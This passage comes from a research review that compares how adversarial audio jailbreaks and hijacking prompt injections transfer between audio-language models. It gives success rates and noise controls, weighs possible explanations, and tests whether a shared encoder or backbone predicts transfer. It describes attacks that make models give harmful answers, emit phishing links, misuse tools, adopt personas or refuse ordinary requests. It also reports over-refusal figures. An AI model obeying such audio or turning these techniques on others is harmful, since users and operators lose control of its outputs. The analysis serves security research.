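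### Why does Qwen2-Audio resist?

The low rate on Qwen2-Audio is the most reliable result in the test. It includes all 50 requests and audio from seven other models, for a total of 3,500 tries. The average success rate of 0.5% corresponds to about 18 successes, including nine from LLaSM's audio and one from BLSP's. Even if every success were a harmless answer that the judge mistook for a harmful one, the judge would have made that mistake on only one answer in 200. OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o-Audio was also resistant, with a 0% success rate on the same harmful requests.

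The transfer results don't fit well with Chen, Song and colleagues' suggestion that Qwen2-Audio resists attacks because its developers trained it on private data. Unusual data would give Qwen2-Audio different internal features from the other models, so a change that exploits their features would have no effect on it. But audio made on Qwen2-Audio should then also transfer unusually poorly to the others. Instead, its success rate falls within the same 7% to 17% range as audio made on the other models, and leaving out the hardest target raises Qwen2-Audio's average by only one or two percentage points.

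This doesn't rule out the explanation, since transfer need not be equal in both directions. Private data could also matter by teaching Qwen2-Audio to refuse more firmly. Chu and colleagues describe three stages of training: pretraining on audio, fine-tuning on instructions, and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the answers that people prefer. If the later stages made Qwen2-Audio more likely to refuse, attacks optimized on other models would work less often on it, but attacks optimized on Qwen2-Audio could still transfer to other models. An attacker who has Qwen2-Audio's gradients can still overcome its refusals, as the white-box rate of 83.6% shows, but audio optimized on another model may not shift its response far enough in the right direction.

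Qwen2-Audio also refuses often in other tests. *VoiceBench* (2024), a set of tests for voice assistants, includes spoken AdvBench requests and counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase like "Sorry, I cannot". According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2-Audio refused 503 of the 520 requests (96.73%). It also refuses many harmless requests. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), which consists of spoken questions that only seem harmful, Qwen2-Audio refused 82.80%, compared with 68.06% for Step-Audio-2-mini and 58.71% for the newer Qwen3-Omni. A model that refuses this often would probably refuse transferred audio in which the harmful request is still clearly audible.

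This account is hard to support because few of the other targets have comparable scores, and high refusal rates aren't unusual. In the same Qwen2.5-Omni report, MERaLiON refuses 94.81% of the AdvBench requests and MiniCPM-o 97.69%, but neither was in the transfer test. Mini-Omni, which was in the test, gave no harmful answer to about 40 of the 50 plain requests, but nearly half of those 40 succeeded at least once with audio from LLaSM. Some of Mini-Omni's original responses to those requests may have been poor answers rather than refusals. *VoiceBench* lists its backbone as Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, while Qwen2-Audio's has about seven billion parameters.

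A third possibility is that only unusually specific changes work on Qwen2-Audio, but this wouldn't explain why it was the hardest target for transferred audio and BLSP the easiest. When Chen, Song and colleagues reused one universal change across many recordings, the white-box ASR₁ on Qwen2-Audio fell from 83.6% to 32.0%, the largest drop among the eight models. The universal attack also had a size limit 50 times tighter, which may also have lowered the rate. BLSP's rate fell almost as much, from 69.2% to 30.0%.

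Firm refusal seems the most likely of the three explanations, and the paper's second scenario, with the fixed rude phrase, could help test it. The white-box attack on Qwen2-Audio succeeds every time in that scenario. If audio optimized on other models to produce the phrase also worked on Qwen2-Audio, the model's resistance would come mainly from refusing harmful requests. If that audio failed on Qwen2-Audio but worked on the other targets, a difference in internal features would become more plausible.

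## What did the other transfer tests find?

Four other studies tested optimized audio on models other than the ones it was made on, with results ranging from no transfer to about 70%. In SpeechGuard, transferred audio succeeded 8% of the time on average, and the audit of AdvWave-P found no transfer. The high rates come from GRM, which changes the spectrogram, and from an attack that makes a model produce a fixed sentence instead of a harmful answer. In GRM, random edits to the audio worked almost as well as the transferred change on one of the two models with high rates.

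### SpeechGuard: four in-house models

Peri and colleagues ran their main transfer test on four models they had built themselves and never released. All four use the same frozen audio encoder and similar training data, so an attacker with one of them would already know a lot about the others. Two are built on Flan-T5-XL, a language model with three billion parameters. The researchers trained one, S-FlanT5-ASR, on speech recognition before teaching it to answer questions, and skipped that step for the other, S-FlanT5. The other two models, S-Mistral and S-Mistral-FT, are built on Mistral-7B, and S-Mistral-FT's backbone also had safety training on text.

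Fifteen people read 180 harmful questions aloud, whereas the other jailbreak tests used synthetic voices. Each question comes at two sampling rates, for a total of 360 recordings, though the two versions are hardly independent tests. The table gives the success rates for recordings that the target had handled safely without an attack.

| Optimized on | Played to S-FlanT5 | Played to S-FlanT5-ASR | Played to S-Mistral | Played to S-Mistral-FT |
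|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 | 93.4% | 6.0% | 17.8% | 11.6% |
| S-FlanT5-ASR | 3.7% | 95.2% | 14.2% | 6.6% |
| S-Mistral | 1.2% | 2.3% | 96.6% | 11.9% |
| S-Mistral-FT | 0.0% | 1.7% | 19.5% | 97.0% |
| Nothing (quiet noise, three tries) | 0.3% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Nothing (louder noise, three tries) | 0.6% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 7.3% |
| Recordings counted | 351 | 351 | 292 | 302 |

The paper states the last count, and the other three can be calculated from its safety rates. The 12 transfer rates average 8%, compared with 10% in the paper's abstract. The four white-box rates average 96%.

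As in AUDIOJAILBREAK, transfer depended more on the target model than on the source model. Average transfer rates ranged from 1.6% to 17.2% across target models, but only from 5.1% to 11.8% across source models. Attacks from each of the other three models transferred most often to S-Mistral, even though two of those models have a different backbone.

The S-Mistral results are also good evidence that the source model's gradients can help on another model. Audio optimized on S-Mistral-FT succeeded against S-Mistral on 57 of 292 recordings. The louder noise succeeded on only ten, even with three tries per recording, and it was much louder than the optimized changes. The quiet noise, which had about the same energy as the optimized changes, did no better than the louder noise. So something specific in the optimized changes carried over, though it worked on fewer than one recording in five.

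The evidence is weaker for S-Mistral-FT. Its transfer rates of 6.6% to 11.9% are close to the 5.0% and 7.3% for noise, although the noise rates would probably have been lower with a single try. The extra safety training came with less vulnerability to transferred audio but not to noise. With only one such pair of models, this difference could easily be due to chance in training.

The two Flan-T5 models resisted nearly all the transferred audio, including audio optimized on the other Flan-T5 model. White-box attacks succeeded on them almost as often as on the Mistral models, but took more optimization steps. For the Mistral models, 80% of the successful attacks needed fewer than 20 steps, compared with up to 40 for the Flan-T5 models. The white-box rate doesn't reflect this difference because it counts all successful attacks equally, regardless of how many steps they took. A model that takes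 more steps to break with its own gradients may also be harder to break with another model's.

Another possible explanation is that the Flan-T5 models are worse at answering questions in general. Before any attack, they gave useful answers to only 26% and 42% of harmless questions, compared with about 80% for the Mistral models. An answer counts as a jailbreak only if it is both unsafe and relevant, so a model that often fails to give useful answers will produce fewer jailbreaks.

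SpeechGPT was the only publicly available target. Peri and colleagues tested it with audio made on the two Flan-T5 models, and the audio did no better than noise. They give no result for audio made on the Mistral models. SpeechGPT is also a discrete model with a different encoder, so it differs from the Flan-T5 models in almost every way.

### A different question on the same model

SpeechGuard's *cross-prompt* test, which is easy to confuse with transfer between models, applies a change optimized for one question to another question on the same model. The researchers cut or repeated each change to fit the length of the new recording.

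Peri and colleagues tried ten such changes on each question and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rates were 5.1% for both Flan-T5 models, 8.2% for S-Mistral and 7.9% for S-Mistral-FT. They describe this as slightly better than noise, but they tried noise only three times per question. If the tries were independent, each borrowed change would have succeeded about 0.5% to 0.9% of the time, and each burst of noise about 0.1% to 2.5%. By that estimate, noise did as well or better per try on three of the four models.

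These changes thus depended heavily on the recording they were made for. When Peri and colleagues tested transfer between models, they used the easier condition and kept each change on its original recording. An attacker who wanted one sound to work on many recordings and several models would need a different method, such as a universal perturbation.

### GRM: a universal change to the spectrogram

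Wang and colleagues tested that combination. They used 416 AdvBench requests to optimize one universal perturbation on each of four models (Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, LLaMA-Omni2 and MERaLiON), then tested it on 104 held-out requests. To measure transfer, they applied each model's perturbation to the other three.

The success rate fell in most of the 12 pairs. The paper highlights two exceptions, both using a perturbation optimized on Qwen2.5-Omni, which succeeded on 71.15% of requests on LLaMA-Omni2 and 70.19% on MERaLiON. These are the highest rates any of the studies reports for transferring an optimized jailbreak between open models.

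A high no-attack baseline can't explain these results. LLaMA-Omni2 complied with 27 of the 104 plain requests and with 74 after the change, so it complied with at least 47 of the 77 requests it had first refused (61%). For MERaLiON, the same calculation gives at least 66 of 97 (68%).

But the comparison with plain speech does not show how much the optimization contributed. Wang and colleagues did not test random noise on these two targets, but they did test two attacks that edit recordings without gradients, using the same requests and judge. Best-of-N normally applies random edits to a recording until one works, but here it made only one. Jailbreak-AudioBench applied one edit drawn at random from 32 kinds. The table also gives the word error rate, which is roughly the share of words a model gets wrong when transcribing ordinary speech with the same kind of change.

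| Audio | Success on LLaMA-Omni2 | Word errors | Success on MERaLiON | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 25.96% | 11.04% | 6.73% | 4.93% |
| One random edit (Jailbreak-AudioBench) | 51.92% | 30.81% | 44.23% | 12.61% |
| One random edit (Best-of-N) | 68.27% | 74.60% | 50.96% | 54.35% |
| Optimized on Qwen2.5-Omni | 71.15% | 42.96% | 70.19% | 28.96% |
| Optimized on the target itself | 81.73% | 15.51% | 92.31% | 6.71% |

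On LLaMA-Omni2, the transferred perturbation succeeded on only three more requests than a single random edit from Best-of-N, so most of the 71% success rate could come from damaged speech, which the model handles badly. On MERaLiON, the transferred perturbation succeeded on 20 more requests than the best random edit and caused fewer transcription errors, so the optimization probably contributed there. But MERaLiON's rate also rose from 7% to 44% with the milder set of random edits, so a good part of its 70% may also be achievable without gradients.

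Errors by the automatic judge complicate this comparison. Three people checked 20 of Qwen2-Audio's answers for each attack. For Best-of-N, the judge had counted ten jailbreaks and the people counted 7.7 on average. For GRM's white-box attack, the figures were 18 and 17.3. The judge therefore seems to overcount jailbreaks more for random edits than for optimized changes, at least on that model. Nobody labeled the answers to transferred changes by hand, so it is unknown whether the judge overcounts those too. Their word error rate is 43%, so some of them may be as confused as the answers to Best-of-N.

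The written prompt that came with the attack audio probably made transfer easier. It told the model to answer in steps and to begin with the same affirmative phrase that the perturbation was optimized to produce. On Qwen2-Audio, random noise raised the success rate by only two points, so the prompt can't do much on its own if the noise test also used it. But it might help a perturbation that only partly works on a new model. An attacker who controlled the audio but not the written prompt would lose that help.

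Second, all four models compute the spectrogram the same way, so the perturbation reaches each target's encoder intact. Wang and colleagues also converted the perturbed spectrograms back into waveforms to measure sound quality, but they report no transfer rates for the reconstructed audio.

### Did wider frequency coverage help?

GRM normally changes 48 of the spectrogram's 128 frequency bands. This barely worked on Qwen2.5-Omni, where the white-box rate was only 25.96% even with 96 bands. Wang and colleagues therefore changed all 128 bands for that model, which raised the rate to 87.50%. They suggest that changing more bands may partly explain both the stronger transfer and the extra transcription errors.

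The link to transcription errors is well supported. On Qwen2-Audio, going from 48 selected bands to all 128 raised the word error rate from 3.59% to 13.72%.

The link to transfer is harder to judge because only one source model, Qwen2.5-Omni, had full coverage. Its perturbation might transfer well because it covers every band, or because a model that is harder to break forces the optimizer to find a more general change. Covering more bands does not always make an attack stronger, since on Qwen2-Audio it lowered the white-box rate from 92.31% to 78.85%. Coverage alone also can't explain transfer, because Wang and colleagues tried the same perturbation on Qwen2-Audio and don't list that model among those where it transferred strongly. Qwen2-Audio also resisted transferred audio best in AUDIOJAILBREAK.

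Transferring full-coverage perturbations optimized on the other three models would separate the two explanations. If those perturbations also reached 70%, coverage would be the likely cause. Testing random noise across all 128 bands, with the same size limit, would show how much of the effect comes from random disturbance alone.

### The AdvWave-P audit: no transfer in either direction

In the audit, Chen, Kim and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni the same synthetic speech. The transfer test used 50 requests, while the other rates in this table come from all 520 AdvBench requests.

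| | Played to Qwen2-Audio | Played to LLaMA-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| No optimized change | 0.8% | 41% |
| Optimized on Qwen2-Audio | 76.7% | No transfer |
| Optimized on LLaMA-Omni | No transfer | 61% |

The null result for Qwen2-Audio is the more informative of the two. The model almost never complies with plain requests, so even a few successes would have stood out. If none of 50 files worked, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 7%. This is consistent with the 0.5% average for Qwen2-Audio in AUDIOJAILBREAK.

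LLaMA-Omni was not an ideal source for that test, though, because optimization raised its own rate by only 20 points. Many of its "successful" files therefore contain a change that the model didn't need in order to comply, and that change may have little effect on other models.

LLaMA-Omni's high baseline could hide a modest effect. A transferred change that raised it from 41% to 51% would add only about five answers in 50, which is well within chance. The audit therefore rules out a large effect on LLaMA-Omni, but not one of the size common elsewhere. In AUDIOJAILBREAK, for example, LLaMA-Omni complied with eight of 28 files made on LLaSM. The two studies could differ because of the source model, the tighter limit on the change, or how each counted.

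### Making a model produce a fixed sentence

The other relevant transfer test involves prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) study AudioHijack, an attack in which someone tampers with a recording that another person will give to a model. A user might, for example, ask for a summary of a meeting, and the model instead announces that it will talk like a pirate, or calls a tool that the user never asked for. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the researchers optimize each sound over 100 instructions and test it on 100 others.

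They optimized audio on 13 open models, and average success rates across types of misbehavior ranged from 79% to 96%. These are white-box rates. For the transfer test they kept only attempts that had succeeded on a local copy of the source model, 50 for each type of misbehavior, and sent the audio to models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral AI:

| What the sound makes the model do | Phi-4-Multimodal audio on hosted Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini audio on hosted Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Mini audio on hosted Voxtral Small |
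|---|---|---|---|
| Say it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Give a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |
| Average | 75% | 72% | 45% |

Only the last column measures transfer to a different model. Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini, but its backbone has 24 billion parameters instead of three billion and comes from a different model. In the first two columns, the model is nominally the same and only the setup around it changes, such as the hidden prompt that describes the available tools.

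That makes the middle column a useful control, and no other study has one like it. All of these attempts had worked locally, but more than a quarter failed on the hosted version of the same model. The 45% success rate on Voxtral Small is therefore better compared with the 72% on the hosted Voxtral Mini than with the 100% achieved locally. Sampling may account for part of the loss in the middle column, since a sound that worked once might not work again.

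Some of the 45% could have causes other than the optimization. A model might say that it can't hear anything or can't help just because the audio sounds odd, and Chen, Wang and colleagues report no noise control for this test. But odd-sounding audio alone is very unlikely to make a model talk like a pirate or call the attacker's chosen tool. These behaviors occurred in 55% and 41% of attempts, respectively, so the optimized audio clearly carried specific content from one model to the other.

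How often a *new* sound would transfer is less certain. The attack has two target sentences for each type of misbehavior except tool misuse, with one recording for each sentence, so the 50 attempts behind a figure may be a couple of sounds tried with many different user instructions. The results show that transfer can happen between these two models, but they aren't enough to estimate a rate for sounds in general. Chen, Wang and colleagues say that transfer remains insufficient, especially between model families.

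AudioHijack may help explain why SpeechGPT, a discrete model, was hard to attack in earlier tests. Chen, Wang and colleagues approximated gradients through the step that turns sound into tokens, and their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on most models, including two discrete ones. On SpeechGPT it succeeded only 15% to 42% of the time, depending on the misbehavior. They attribute this to SpeechGPT's small set of about 1,000 audio tokens, which gives an attacker fewer ways to steer the output than the more than 16,300 tokens in the other two discrete models. If SpeechGPT is this hard to control with its own approximate gradients, it is less surprising that audio made on other models fails on it. That failure is weak evidence about how well attacks transfer to discrete models with larger token sets.

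### Why a fixed sentence is a different test

A jailbreak has to overcome a model's training to refuse. An attack that makes the model say "Sorry, I'm unable to help" or talk like a pirate does not. A model that refuses very firmly could therefore be easy to hijack but hard to jailbreak, and a high rate on the first test would not predict a high rate on the second.

In another way, the fixed sentence is harder. An affirmative opening is often enough for a jailbreak, but to get a particular web address, the attacker must control every character. On Voxtral Small, the web address target had the lowest success rate in the table. Jailbreak rates and fixed-sentence rates can't be converted into each other, even for the same pair of models.

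The fixed sentence makes success easier to score, because whether an answer contains a given link is rarely disputable and models almost never produce such a sentence without an attack. It is therefore a cleaner test of whether two models respond to the same features of a sound, though it shows less about how much harm a transferred jailbreak could do.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, also used fixed outputs. All their experiments use Qwen2-Audio, so the transfer their paper discusses is not between models. They optimized short noises to make Qwen2-Audio output commands such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events", and counted only exact matches as successes. Each noise worked in all ten runs, for every command, length and loudness they tried. With extra preparation, a noise also worked when they played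 it from a laptop and recorded it on a phone.

Sadasivan and colleagues use "transferability" to mean that an attack still works under a different system instruction, the standing text that tells a model how to behave. They replaced the default with one that told Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise, and the sound for "Hey Qwen" still worked every time. This is good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on the exact instructions around it. The test doesn't show whether the sound would work on another model, which they leave to future work.

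Their second attack might be more likely to transfer. It aims to disrupt speech recognition by pushing the audio encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value, without using the backbone. Qwen2-Audio's encoder is based on a version of Whisper that many other models also use, but the researchers did not test this noise on any of those models.

### Rates that do not measure transfer

Researchers measured most of the high success rates in this field on the same model they used to optimize the audio. These include the main results for AdvWave, for the universal attack "I am bad", and for WhisperInject, the attack in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*. When such a paper lists several models, the researchers ran a separate optimization for each, so the results don't show that one sound worked on all of them. The AdvWave scores in JALMBench aren't transfer rates either, because they come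 from the version that rewords the request.

The most striking gap in the measurements is in AudioHijack. Chen, Wang and colleagues optimized audio for 13 open models but report transfer for only one of the 156 possible pairs of source and target. Testing the other pairs would also have made the evidence much more current, because the 13 models include several that appear in none of the jailbreak transfer tests, such as Kimi-Audio, Gemma-3n and GLM-4-Voice. The newest models in those tests, including Qwen2.5-Omni, LLaMA-Omni2 and Voxtral, date from 2025, and none of the tests includes Qwen3-Omni.

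The next table shows the transfer rates from these four studies beside the most useful comparison from each. It leaves out the 71 pairs from AUDIOJAILBREAK, which average 14%. The SpeechGuard rows give the range over all sources. "Files" means recordings or requests, except in the last row, where it means attempts.

| Attack | Source | Target | Transfer rate | Comparison | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
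| SpeechGuard | Three in-house models | S-FlanT5 | 0.0–3.7% | Noise, three tries: 0.3–0.6% | 351 |
| SpeechGuard | Three in-house models | S-FlanT5-ASR | 1.7–6.0% | Noise, three tries: 1.7–2.8% | 351 |
| SpeechGuard | Three in-house models | S-Mistral | 14.2–19.5% | Noise, three tries: 2.7–3.4% | 292 |
| SpeechGuard | Three in-house models | S-Mistral-FT | 6.6–11.9% | Noise, three tries: 5.0–7.3% | 302 |
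| SpeechGuard | S-FlanT5 and S-FlanT5-ASR | SpeechGPT | 6.3% and 10.4% | Noise, three tries: 20.3–22.2% | 158 |
| GRM | Qwen2.5-Omni | LLaMA-Omni2 | 71.15% | One random edit: 51.92–68.27% | 104 |
| GRM | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | 70.19% | One random edit: 44.23–50.96% | 104 |
| GRM | The four models | The other ten pairs | Mostly well below white-box rates | Plain speech: 6.73–25.96% | 104 |
| AdvWave-P | Qwen2-Audio | LLaMA-Omni | No transfer | Plain speech: 41% | 50 |
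| AdvWave-P | LLaMA-Omni | Qwen2-Audio | No transfer | Plain speech: 0.8% | 50 |
| AudioHijack (fixed outputs) | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small | 14–65% | Hosted Voxtral Mini: 52–97% | 50 per misbehavior |

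## Does a shared audio encoder or language model predict which transfers succeed?

Developers build many open audio-language models from the same few parts, so two models can share an audio encoder or a language backbone. A shared part seems to raise the transfer success rate by a few percentage points at most, so a developer can tell little about a model's exposure from its list of components. How often the target refuses plain requests is a much better predictor.

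### Two hypotheses

The encoder hypothesis holds that an optimized change to the audio works mainly by distorting the encoder's output. Audio optimized on one model should then work on others with the same encoder, even if their language models differ. When the encoders have identical weights, the same file produces the same vectors in both models, so the models can differ only in how they process them.

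The backbone hypothesis is that an optimized audio jailbreak works mainly by pushing the language model into a state where it complies. If so, the jailbreak should transfer between audio-language models built on the same language model, even if their audio encoders differ.

The strong version of each hypothesis is that sharing the component, either the audio encoder or the language model, is enough for most attacks to transfer. The weak version is only that attacks transfer to a given target more often from models that share the component than from models that don't.

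*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) makes it plausible that a shared encoder predicts transfer. Its attack optimizes one sound per command using only the encoder. When the sounds were reused on recordings from datasets not used in the optimization, Qwen2-Audio responded as intended 73% to 93% of the time on average, depending on the command. So controlling the encoder's output can be enough to control the model. But the paper reports results only for Qwen2-Audio, and the transfer it measures is between datasets, not between models.

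### What the models are made of

The table lists the parts of each model in the transfer tests. "Frozen" means that the developers left the encoder's weights unchanged, and "retrained" means that they trained it further. A dagger marks entries based on what is generally reported about a model. The other entries come from the model's own paper or from a study that tested it.

| Model | Audio encoder | Adapter | Language backbone |
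|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | Whisper-large-v2, retrained | Pooling layer | Qwen-7B |
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper-large-v3, retrained | Pooling layer | Qwen-7B |
| Mini-Omni | Whisper-small† | Small trained network† | Qwen2-0.5B |
| Mini-Omni2 | Whisper-small† | Small trained network† | Qwen2-0.5B† |
| SALMONN | Whisper-large-v2, frozen, plus a second encoder for other sounds† | Q-Former | Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama† |
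| LLaSM | Whisper-large-v2, frozen† | Linear layer† | Usually a Chinese Llama-2-7B† |
| BLSP | Whisper-small, frozen† | Convolutional layers† | Llama-2-7B† |
| LLaMA-Omni | Whisper-large-v3, frozen† | Small trained network† | Llama-3.1-8B† |
| SpeechGPT | HuBERT, turned into tokens | None | Llama-7B |
| ICHIGO | A Whisper encoder, turned into tokens† | None | Llama 3, 8B† |
| SpeechGuard's four models | One Conformer, frozen | Two convolutional layers | Flan-T5-XL or Mistral-7B |
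| Qwen2.5-Omni | Whisper-large-v3, retrained† | Small trained network† | Qwen2.5-7B† |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | Whisper-large-v3, frozen† | Small trained network† | Qwen2.5-7B† |
| MERaLiON | Whisper-large-v3, retrained† | Small trained network† | Gemma-2-9B† |
| Voxtral Mini and Small | One encoder based on Whisper | Layers that shorten the sequence fourfold | Two different Mistral models |

Audio-language models built from the same encoder or language model don't necessarily share its weights, because further training can change them. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen-Audio*, started with Whisper-large-v2 and trained the encoder on more than 30 tasks while the language model stayed frozen. They then froze the encoder and trained the language model to follow instructions, so both parts of the finished chat model differ from the originals.

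LLaMA-Omni2 has a Qwen backbone despite its name, so it is more closely related to Qwen2.5-Omni than to the original LLaMA-Omni.

### One frozen encoder, two backbones

SpeechGuard is the best-controlled test of the encoder hypothesis because Peri and colleagues gave all four models the same frozen encoder. No transfer rate between the models exceeded 19.5%, which rules out the strong version of the hypothesis, at least for this encoder and attack.

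The same test gives the backbone hypothesis some support. On each of the four targets, the most successful source was the one with the same backbone:

| Target | Source with the same backbone | Sources with the other backbone |
|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 | 3.7% | 0.0% and 1.2% |
| S-FlanT5-ASR | 6.0% | 1.7% and 2.3% |
| S-Mistral | 19.5% | 14.2% and 17.8% |
| S-Mistral-FT | 11.9% | 6.6% and 11.6% |

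The advantage of a shared backbone is about three points on average, and part of it may come from the size of the perturbation. Attacks on the Flan-T5 models needed perturbations with roughly 2.5 to 4 times as much energy, relative to the speech, as attacks on the Mistral models. So on the two Flan-T5 targets, the source with the same backbone also supplied the louder perturbation.

On the Mistral targets, the source with the same backbone came first even though it was quieter, so loudness can't explain its lead. But its lead over the best source with the other backbone was small. On S-Mistral it succeeded on 57 recordings, compared with 52 for the other source, and on S-Mistral-FT it succeeded on 36, compared with 35.

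The two Flan-T5 models are the hardest case for both hypotheses to explain, because few attacks transferred between them even though they have the same frozen encoder and the same frozen backbone. Peri and colleagues trained only the convolutional layers, the weights that combine the encoder's layers, and some small add-ons to the backbone, which total about 27 million parameters, less than 1% of the model. The main difference between the two models is that one received extra speech-recognition training.

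### Models that start from Whisper-large-v3

Wang and colleagues say that all four models in their GRM test use Whisper-large-v3 as the encoder. The success rate still fell in most of the 12 pairs, whereas the strong encoder hypothesis predicts high transfer rates in all of them. The frequency bands that mattered most for the attack also differed between models.

A shared encoder alone doesn't explain the two high transfer rates, on LLaMA-Omni2 and MERaLiON, either. If the encoder determined transfer, Qwen2.5-Omni's perturbation should have worked as well on Qwen2-Audio, which started from the same checkpoint, but Qwen2-Audio isn't among the reported exceptions.

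These two rates also allow a rough test of the backbone hypothesis. Qwen2.5-Omni and LLaMA-Omni2 both have Qwen2.5 backbones, while MERaLiON's comes from Google's Gemma family. Yet out of 104 requests, the perturbation succeeded on only one more with LLaMA-Omni2 than with MERaLiON.

Relative to plain speech, the unrelated model changed more than LLaMA-Omni2 did. LLaMA-Omni2's higher baseline left less room for a gain, which could hide some benefit from the shared backbone, but these results give no evidence of such a benefit.

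The AdvWave-P audit found no transfer between another pair of models that appear to share an encoder. Chen, Kim and colleagues report that Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper-large-v3. LLaMA-Omni's spectrogram has 128 bands, which is consistent with large-v3 and rules out older Whisper versions, which use 80. Because LLaMA-Omni has a high baseline, only the failure on Qwen2-Audio provides much evidence.

Voxtral is the only case that appears to support the encoder hypothesis. Audio optimized on Voxtral Mini succeeded in 45% of attempts on Voxtral Small, which has the same encoder but a different backbone. This result doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because the two models also share a developer and probably much of their training, and nobody tested the same audio on a model with a different encoder.

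### Regrouping the largest test

AUDIOJAILBREAK has enough source-target pairs to test the weak version of the encoder hypothesis. Its eight source models fall into three groups by Whisper checkpoint: small, large-v2 and large-v3. Raw transfer rates would be misleading because almost every source does well on BLSP and almost none does well on Qwen2-Audio. A fairer measure is the difference between each rate and that target's average across all sources.

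The next table shows this for every pair of models with the same checkpoint. Chen, Song and colleagues report the rates, which are the share of attempts that succeeded. The differences in parentheses are calculated from their matrix.

| Models | Shared checkpoint | From the first to the second | From the second to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2 | Whisper-small | 22.6% (+14.3) | 20.3% (+5.6) |
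| Mini-Omni and BLSP | Whisper-small | 30.8% (−6.6) | 11.3% (−3.4) |
| Mini-Omni2 and BLSP | Whisper-small | 23.1% (−14.3) | 2.2% (−6.1) |
| Qwen-Audio and SALMONN | Whisper-large-v2 | 36.7% (+17.3) | 22.5% (+10.2) |
| Qwen-Audio and LLaSM | Whisper-large-v2 | 0.3% (−1.7) | 17.5% (+5.2) |
| SALMONN and LLaSM | Whisper-large-v2 | 3.3% (+1.3) | 20.0% (+0.6) |
| Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni | Whisper-large-v3 | 14.3% (−6.1) | 0.0% (−0.5) |

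The 14 differences average +1.1 points. Seven are positive and seven are negative, and the median is almost exactly zero. After correcting for how well each source transfers in general, the average is about +1.2 points.

Chance alone could easily produce a gain of this size. Randomly assigning the three checkpoints to the eight models, with group sizes unchanged, gives average gains that vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

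The result also depends on which models are included. Removing one model at a time moves the average from −1.5 points (without Qwen-Audio) to +4.6 points (without BLSP). An error in one entry of the component table could have a similar effect. None of these versions comes close to closing the gap of more than 50 points between transferred and white-box attacks.

### The pairs behind the average

The two Mini-Omni models look like the best evidence that shared parts help, because audio optimized on either one succeeds on the other in a larger share of tries than audio from any other model. But they have the same encoder and backbone and come from closely related projects, so the result can't show which similarity matters. The ranking also depends on the measure. If a file counts as successful when it works at least once, Mini-Omni2's audio succeeded on Mini-Omni for 22 of 40 requests, and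 Qwen-Audio's succeeded for 23.

Comparing Qwen-Audio with Qwen2-Audio tests the effect of a shared language model more directly, because both started from Qwen-7B but their encoders started from different Whisper checkpoints. Audio optimized on Qwen-Audio failed on Qwen2-Audio in all 500 tries. Audio optimized on Qwen2-Audio succeeded on Qwen-Audio 12.5% of the time, close to the 12.3% average for Qwen-Audio as a target.

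The shared backbone gave no visible help in either direction. The 0% result is weak evidence about the backbone, because three of the seven sources scored 0% on Qwen2-Audio and the best reached only 1.8%. The 12.5% result is stronger evidence, because other sources did succeed on Qwen-Audio, but that target has only about eight requests.

A single pair of models can be misleading evidence about whether a shared audio encoder predicts transfer. Qwen-Audio, SALMONN and LLaSM all started from Whisper-large-v2, but audio optimized on Qwen-Audio worked on SALMONN in 36.7% of tries and on LLaSM in 0.3%. Looking at only one of these targets could therefore suggest either that a shared encoder helps transfer or that it doesn't. The 36.7% probably represents 11 successes in 30 tries on three requests, and the 0.3% is about one success in 390 tries.

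SALMONN and LLaSM make a cleaner comparison because both developers reportedly kept the Whisper encoder frozen, so the encoder weights should be identical. The gains between these two models are only 1.3 and 0.6 points. The gains between Qwen-Audio and SALMONN are large, even though one of those two encoders had been extensively retrained. We would expect the opposite pattern under the encoder hypothesis.

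### Does a related backbone do better?

In AUDIOJAILBREAK, only the Mini-Omni pair and the Qwen-Audio pair share a backbone. Their four transfer rates are on average 4.9 points above the averages for their target models, but the whole gain comes from the Mini-Omni pair.

Grouping the models more broadly, by language model family, uses more of the data. Four of the source models have a Qwen backbone and four have one descended from Llama. On continuous targets from their own family, sources do 1.7 points better than the target averages. There are 35 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four, and four of these splits, including the real one, show a gain at least this large. This result is slightly more suggestive than the encoder result, but chance could still produce it.

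The broad families also group together language models from separate training runs. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 count as one family, and so do Qwen-7B and Qwen2-0.5B. A weak result for families therefore doesn't rule out a stronger effect for identical backbones.

A high transfer rate between related models may be only weak evidence that a shared backbone helps. Attacks from LLaMA-Omni, which has a Llama 3 backbone like ICHIGO's, transferred to ICHIGO most often, with 10 of about 27 files succeeding. Qwen-Audio, which has an unrelated backbone, came second with nine.

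### What speech recognizers and image models add

Speech recognizers have no separate chat model behind the encoder, so they provide different evidence about how much the audio side matters. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that attacks made on Whisper-small transfer to Whisper-tiny and Whisper-large. Most of the older attacks in its comparison transferred poorly to HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 recognizers, which have different encoders and produce text differently.

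*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) finds a similar divide. Attacks that transferred among HuBERT- and Wav2Vec2-type recognizers had almost no effect on Whisper-small. Its word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its clean-speech rate of roughly 4% in all 12 set-ups and with all four attack methods.

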